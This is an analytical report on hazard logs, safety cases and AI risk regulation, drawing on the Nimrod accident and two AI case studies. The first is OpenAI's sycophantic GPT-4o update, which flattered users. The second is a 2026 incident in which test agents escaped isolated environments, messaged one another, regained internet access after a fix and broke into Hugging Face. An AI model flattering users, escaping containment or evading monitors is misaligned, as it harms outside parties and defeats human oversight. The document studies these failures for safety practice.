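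Prompting techniques can improve without any change to the system, so no change request will trigger a review. The practical answer is to borrow NOPSEMA's use of a fixed interval and retest the model every few months with the best techniques then available. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they typically scheduled capability tests before deployment, during training and after deployment.

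Fine-tuning splits responsibility for hazards between the developer and the customer. The developer can't test a model that a customer has just fine-tuned, and the customer may not know which of the developer's log entries depended on behaviour that fine-tuning can remove. When a hazard belongs to another project, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the information to be passed to the person responsible there and the transfer to be recorded in the log. A developer could do the same by giving customers a list of the log entries that fine-tuning reopens.

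When a model is updated, it seems better to keep the existing log than to start a new one, even though a log usually describes one identified system and its scope of use. A new log would lose the reasons behind old decisions, including decisions to close hazards as not credible. It also seems better to keep the entry numbers, record the model version beside each piece of evidence, and reopen every entry whose evidence came from the old version. In MA-014, the test of 2,000 conversations no longer counts, but the test of the blocking program still does because that program has not changed.

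Reopening entries only covers hazards already in the log. An update may add others, as fine-tuning on insecure code did in Betley and colleagues' experiments, so each update also calls for a new search. That is a lot of work if a developer updates its model every month, and the count of new entries rarely has time to level off before the model changes again.

### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

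OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had already discussed the risk for a while, and that researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it has an entire section on the subject. But nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it.

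If there had been a log entry, its controls field would probably have listed the main reward signal. During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that its main signal had been holding sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal. Anyone who had read the entry would have had a reason to reopen it before changing the mix of signals. NOPSEMA warns that people may manage a control badly if they do not recognise its importance, and here few people may have thought of the signal as a safety control.

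Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The testers' remark is too vague for a hazard description, but NOPSEMA tells operators to record debated issues and gaps in knowledge as well as settled hazards. If the hazard log had contained an open entry on sycophancy, the people deciding on the launch would have had to explain why the testers' doubts did not matter. They might still have closed the entry, since the numbers they trusted were favourable.

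The system's use had also changed. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 procedure required a new hazard analysis after any significant change in use during service.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try models early. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to list known limitations when it announces smaller updates. These changes amount to adding the missing hazard log entry and several like it. OpenAI also accepts that its tests will miss some problems, which will appear only in use.

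### Agents that left their test environment

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 had more warnings. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, including a research model it did not plan to release. The models were supposed to work in isolated environments, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal service and to reach the internet through it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert in June.

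| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The team did not escalate it far enough for the later responders to know |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity put the internal service out of action | The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials, later rebuilt the service, and let tests resume |
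| 8 July | Agents had set up a new board and regained internet access | Nobody noticed |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into an outside application and then into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents | They stopped the tests and traced the intrusion to their own models |

Each warning reached somebody, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance. A single log that all of them could read, which the UK Ministry of Defence recommends, might have brought the reports together. The outage also shows why an entry's wording matters. Once the security team had fixed the service, an entry reading "agents have obtained credentials for the package service" could reasonably have been closed. An entry reading "agents under test can communicate and reach the internet"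 would have had to stay open, since nobody had shown that the rebuilt service prevented this, and three days later it failed to.

OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards it had for its public products. When it later ran the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test fell by more than a factor of 100. The hazard was therefore under control for customers but not inside the company, and a log covering only the public product would have missed this.

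OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

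The description of the hazard changed as investigators learned more. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's review put the number of attacking agents at about 700, after earlier accounts had suggested one or two. A hazard log would keep both figures and the date of the correction.

An entry in one company's hazard log also does little to help other organisations' tests. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Four days later, the UK's AI Security Institute began a routine test in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory sometimes went beyond the test's scope, this time inside controlled networks built to resemble real ones. OpenAI heard of this on 3 August and says it will work on clearer ways to notify others about incidents and escalate them.

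### Safety cases that update continuously

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting records like these directly to the safety case, borrowing from work on self-driving cars. Software links the claims in a safety case to measurements called safety performance indicators, and helps developers revise the case when an indicator passes its limit. The paper demonstrates this on a template for a case about a model's hacking ability.

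For the medicine assistant, the indicator might be how often the separate program blocks a dose. Suppose it normally blocks 2 doses in 10,000 and the company sets a limit of 5. If a model update raises the rate to 9, entry MA-014 reopens that day, and the claim that depends on it is unsupported until somebody investigates. This is much quicker than a yearly review and would especially help with model updates.

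However, the measurements concern hazards that people have already listed. Before the sycophantic update, OpenAI's indicators looked good, including the one for how much users liked the model. An indicator of completeness would have to count surprises, such as the complaints each month that match no entry in the log. It would work only if people read the complaints looking for unlisted hazards, and it would reveal a hazard only after somebody had encountered it.

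### What developers publish

AI companies publish several kinds of document that serve some of a log's purposes.

| Record | When it changes | Can a reader follow one hazard over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Whenever somebody learns something relevant | Yes, since entries keep their numbers and nobody deletes them |
| System card | A new one with each major model | Only by comparing cards |
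| Risk report | A new one for the models of a given date | Only by comparing reports |
| Safety framework | When the company revises its rules | No, because it describes the process |
| Incident page | As the investigation proceeds | Yes, for that incident |

The incident page comes closest to a log's dated journal. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July and added a dated update on 29 July, so readers can see what the company knew on each date. System cards do not cover the sycophantic update. OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches, but this was one of a series of smaller updates, and the company later admitted that the release notes for it were too thin.

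Governance frameworks set out who should assess what. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and tied it to California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the company's released models and some internal use where a model might evade oversight. That includes the kind of risk involved in the July incident, and the agents had already begun leaving one another messages when the framework was published. A reader could learn from it that such a risk was in scope, but not whether anyone had an open hazard log entry for it.

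The fairest comparison is with the UK Ministry of Defence's hazard log report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. The ministry opens the full log to project staff, auditors and regulators, but not to the public. AI companies have similar reasons to keep a full log private, since an entry about an unfixed security weakness could help an attacker. The ministry also notes that a log could come up in legal proceedings and gives this as a reason to keep it accurate, but a company's lawyers might respond to the same risk by advising staff to write less down.

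A system card is a snapshot, which is useful if the developer also keeps a hazard log to support it, but outsiders usually can't tell whether such a log exists. Suppose one card describes a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, and the next card does not mention it. The developer may have fixed the problem, decided it was minor, or forgotten it. An embedded evaluator could find out by taking ten hazards from an old card and asking for the current status of each, who last changed it, and on what evidence.

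## What compliance with a hazard identification standard shows

An evaluator who picks ten hazards from an old system card and asks what happened to each is doing a small audit. Professional auditors usually work from a standard, a document that sets out how an organisation should do a job, and report whether the organisation conforms to it. A developer can then cite the auditor's report in its safety case.

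### Three findings

Suppose an auditor visits the company that makes the medicine assistant. She could report any of three findings:

1. The procedure exists. The company has a written rule that a team including a pharmacist meets before each release, records hazards in the log, and closes an entry only with a manager's approval.
2. The team followed the procedure. The attendance sheets show a pharmacist at every meeting, the entries have dates, and a manager signed each closure.
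3. The procedure found the hazards. Every significant hazard of the assistant is in the log.

Reading the procedure is enough to show that it exists. Sampling the records and talking to people who were there can show that the team followed it. Neither check shows whether the hazard log is complete, because the team that wrote the records also wrote the log. The attendance sheets and signatures will be in order even if nobody at the meetings thought of the cold syrup that also contains paracetamol.

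A process standard may include a requirement such as "identify the hazards". An auditor can confirm that the team looked for hazards and produced a list. The requirement also seems to cover whether the list is complete, but to assess that, she needs something to compare it with, such as user complaints or a second team's analysis.

Passing an audit can be weak evidence that a company's hazard list is complete. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have complete lists. Most companies follow their own procedures, so 29 of those 30 pass an audit, and so do 63 of the other 70. Of the 92 that pass, 32 per cent have complete lists, compared with 30 per cent of all 100. A fail is more informative, since only one of the eight companies that fail has a complete list. If the auditor also compares each company's hazard log with user complaints, and half of the 70 companies with incomplete lists fail as a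 result, then 64 companies pass and 45 per cent of them have complete lists.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage, and ignited on a hot-air duct.

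Design flaws from three decades contributed to the fire. Manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the pipes were at 400 degrees and that the bay had no fire suppression system.

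The Nimrod had a safety case, which regulations required for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. By 2005 the Nimrod had a numbered list of hazards, an analysis by the firm that knew the design best, and approval from both the customer and the independent adviser.

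BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. The project team later worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". An auditor who checked only whether the duct was on the list would have been satisfied, even though nobody had assessed the hazard properly.

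The project team and QinetiQ accepted this work for several reasons:

- Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.
- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
- The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, did not read the reports carefully and did not follow its own safety management plan.
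- QinetiQ sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

The ministry's logistics organisation was also under pressure to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, which Haddon-Cave thought had distracted people from safety. He said in his speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave says the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

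The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against process standards than it first appears, because the people involved did not follow the process. A reviewer who knew nothing about fuel systems could have counted the open entries and refused to sign. The HAZOP comparisons by Taylor and by Mukharror are better evidence that a team can follow a procedure and still miss hazards, because the teams in them completed the method. The Nimrod case does show that approvals are poor evidence that anybody followed a procedure, since each of the three organisations involved could assume that another had checked the details.

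Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process and not the substance. He also found that people based the safety cases of old aircraft on the original design and ignored wear and age, so the analysis no longer matched the aircraft. After the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. He said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

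Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose warnings Haddon-Cave recommends, describes another trap. A safety case may state that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log in which the status of the hazards is less clear-cut. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it could be true even if a serious hazard is missing from the log.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), he recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own instead of paying contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. In a statement that December, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

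### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

One accident cannot show whether safety cases work in general. The best review of the evidence is *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who support the method and have helped develop it. They found little serious research on whether the money and effort that go into a safety case would do more good elsewhere.

The main study Habli and his co-authors found was a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, which relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, but Habli and his co-authors consider these little more than detailed anecdotes. The NASA report lists seven claims that people make for safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, which is close to a claim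 about completeness. Habli and his co-authors think these claims are too broad to test easily.

Evidence is lacking because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and nobody will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Results from one setting may also not hold in another. The three researchers outline a feasible study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety argument, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the DO-178C guidelines require, by counting software-related safety events over five years of operation. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for a conventional braking system but reduces incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. The researchers doubt that industry would pay for such a study.

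Weak evidence that something works isn't evidence that it fails, and the three researchers point out that most other safety activities are just as hard to evaluate. The detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry that some critics prefer would need the same kind of test. McDermid's doubts about the processes for higher software integrity levels are a reason not to assume they would pass.

Safety cases could also do harm. Leveson argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and Habli and his co-authors accept that this risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. The risk seems particularly high for hazard identification. A team that has to report by a deadline that it has identified all significant hazards has an incentive not to find another one shortly before the report is due.

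### What AI rules require

By late 2026 several standards and laws required or recommended that AI developers identify risks. They differ most in who can check the result.

| Rule | What it requires or recommends | What the developer decides | Who could notice a missing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set up and run a process for assessing AI risks | Objectives, method and criteria | A certification auditor, but she mainly checks the process |
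| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Whether and how to use it | Nobody has to look |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance, including on mapping a system's context and effects | Whether and how to use it | Nobody has to look |
| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | Identify systemic risks before release and significant updates | Which risks to add to a short compulsory list | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases |
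| Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks | What is reasonably foreseeable | For most uses, only the developer before release |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Method and thresholds | Readers of the framework |

The two international standards date from 2023, and Ziosi and colleagues say that they mainly address narrow AI systems, built for one kind of task. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 matter most for an audit because an organisation can be certified against it. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the company chooses its own objectives. A company might set objectives for accuracy and privacy but none for whether lonely users come to depend on its assistant. Its staff could then follow the risk process correctly without listing that danger,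 although the standard also requires an assessment of effects on people and society, which gives them another chance to notice it. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives more practical help with finding hazards. It lists sources of risk, including complex surroundings, hardware problems and a lack of transparency, and recommends consulting incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and experts. A company can use these suggestions as a checklist, but because they are only guidance, an auditor can't fail a company for ignoring them.

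The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations consider effects on individuals, communities and society. Its 2024 profile for generative AI adds misuse and the unsafe reuse of a model for a new purpose. This is broader than most lists of catastrophic risks. But Ziosi and colleagues note that frameworks of this kind do not fully specify the dimensions of an impact assessment, so two teams could follow NIST's advice and produce quite different lists of hazards.

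The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Its signatories provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, using information about the model and past incidents. Ziosi and colleagues write that the code covers a model's capabilities, its tendencies, what its surroundings allow it to do, and other sources of risk.

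The requirement for state-of-the-art methods is useful because it becomes stricter as methods improve. But it is hard to apply to hazard identification because nobody has compared the methods well enough to show which is best. A developer asked whether its methods are state of the art could reasonably reply that it does what its competitors do.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider under the code identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It repeats this until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". As in Kelly's example, a risk that nobody has identified can't affect that decision. The chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, so it would not cover a separate company that builds a medicine assistant on somebody else's model. The chapter would not require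 anyone to look for the confusion between pounds and kilograms.

Developers can choose another way to comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. On its timetable, the European Commission could, from 2 August 2026, request information, demand access to models and order recalls. A regulator with those powers could test a model for a risk that its developer had not listed. The test would give direct evidence of whether the developer's list was complete, but only for the risks the regulator thought to test.

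For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act requires developers to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. European standards bodies are still preparing the standards that will explain how to do this. The Act's requirement is weaker than a claim of completeness. Emergent misalignment surprised specialists, so a developer could have argued in 2024 that it was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument is weaker once a team has published such a result. Safety engineers could use the same wording in a safety case if they explained how they decided what was foreseeable.

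California's law requires much less. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework describing how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and keep it up to date. According to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, large developers must also describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards, and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law replaced a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed.

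California's law lets the state fine a large developer that does not publish a framework or does not follow the one it published. The law therefore covers whether a procedure exists and was followed, but not whether it found the risks. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act will likewise rely on large developers to publish their safety protocols. Both states also require incident reports, which could reveal a missed hazard after it has caused an incident.

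### Frameworks that developers publish

Most large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and now use those frameworks to show compliance. In them, a developer usually lists a few kinds of severe risk, sets a capability threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. Developers therefore decide which dangers are serious before anyone has searched a particular model for hazards.

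Companies have good reasons to test only for a fixed list of dangers. Tests for biological or cyber abilities take months to build, and a company can't build them for every danger somebody might imagine. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find departures from the list but not a missing category, because every test can still take place on time and every result can be below its threshold. She may also find other gaps in these frameworks, like the decisions without an owner that Carlucci and colleagues found.

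Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help to make weapons or speed up AI research, and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. They are less systematic about affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do) and the setting in which people use it. The intrusion into Hugging Face shows why this matters. OpenAI was already testing the agents' hacking skill, but the intrusion also depended on the internal service that the agents had found.

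Another criticism is that an ability is a poor stand-in for risk. A threshold such as "the model can help a beginner make a weapon" leaves out who might want one and what else would stop them. These thresholds also work poorly for harms that depend on circumstances, like rights violations, because a test of the model's performance would not detect them.

For risk identification, Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems and sort each by its cause.

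| Open problem | Cause |
|---|---|
| Covering affordances, ways of deploying a model, and how people interact with it | Developers do not fully apply what people already agree on |
| Covering complex interactions and unknown risks | Established risk management does not fit well |
| Identifying events that have never happened before | Established risk management does not fit well |
| Foreseeing harms that appear only after others build on the model | Established risk management does not fit well |
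| Judging how well safeguards work, when few have a track record | Experts do not agree |

An auditor can fairly criticise a developer for the first problem, because there is an agreed practice to compare its work with. For the other four, she could write that the developer had no good method, but that nobody else has one either. Ziosi and colleagues drew their list from a literature review and say it isn't exhaustive. They did not grade individual companies, so we can't tell from their paper which developers search for risks more thoroughly.

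They also cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend using published taxonomies of AI risks to reduce blind spots but warn that a taxonomy without data behind it may give a misleading impression of completeness. A well-organised framework could give the same impression. Someone who reads four chapters on four risks may forget to ask how the company settled on those four.

### The case for process standards

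Defenders of process standards argue first that nobody could audit hazard identification without required records. This argument doesn't depend on an audit proving completeness. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a hazard log to show which decisions people took, when and why. The Nimrod's records were bad, but Haddon-Cave could count the open hazards in them, and a reviewer in 2004 could have done the same by asking to see them. If BAE Systems had given only its opinion that the aircraft was safe, there would have been no recorded hazards to count.

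Standards also set a minimum. Some companies would do no hazard analysis unless a customer or regulator required it, and even a mediocre analysis finds some hazards. All eight HAZOP teams in Mukharror and colleagues' study, for instance, recorded overpressure from a blocked outlet. But people may stop once they have met the minimum. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry found this with railway safety cases, which people tended to write to satisfy the regulations and not to improve safety.

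Compliance also makes somebody responsible for each omission. Haddon-Cave assigned particular responsibility to ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officials who had run the ministry's logistics organisation. He could do this because people had defined jobs and had signed for particular work. A manager who knows that an inquiry may one day trace a "Tolerable" rating back to her has a reason to read the report before signing it. She also has a reason to protect herself by adding documentation. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases full of impenetrable detail, which consultants often included to justify their invoices.

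Finally, other people can challenge reasoning that is in writing. McDermid and colleagues could point out that OpenAI tracked persuasion and Google DeepMind did not because both companies had published their categories. Anyone can now ask either company for its reasons. This works only if somebody with enough knowledge makes the effort, and Kelly observed that safety projects often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge its assumptions. Outside readers also need more than category names. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should record the scope, the assumptions, the methods of identification and each change. A developer could publish this information about its own hazard search without revealing an unfixed weakness.

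A standard could also require evidence about what the process misses. For example, a developer might have to have a second team search separately and report how the two lists differ, or plant flaws in a model and report how many its own staff found. None of the AI rules in the table requires a developer to measure how many hazards its identification process misses. A developer with a poor detection rate could still conform to such a rule, but the auditor could report the result.
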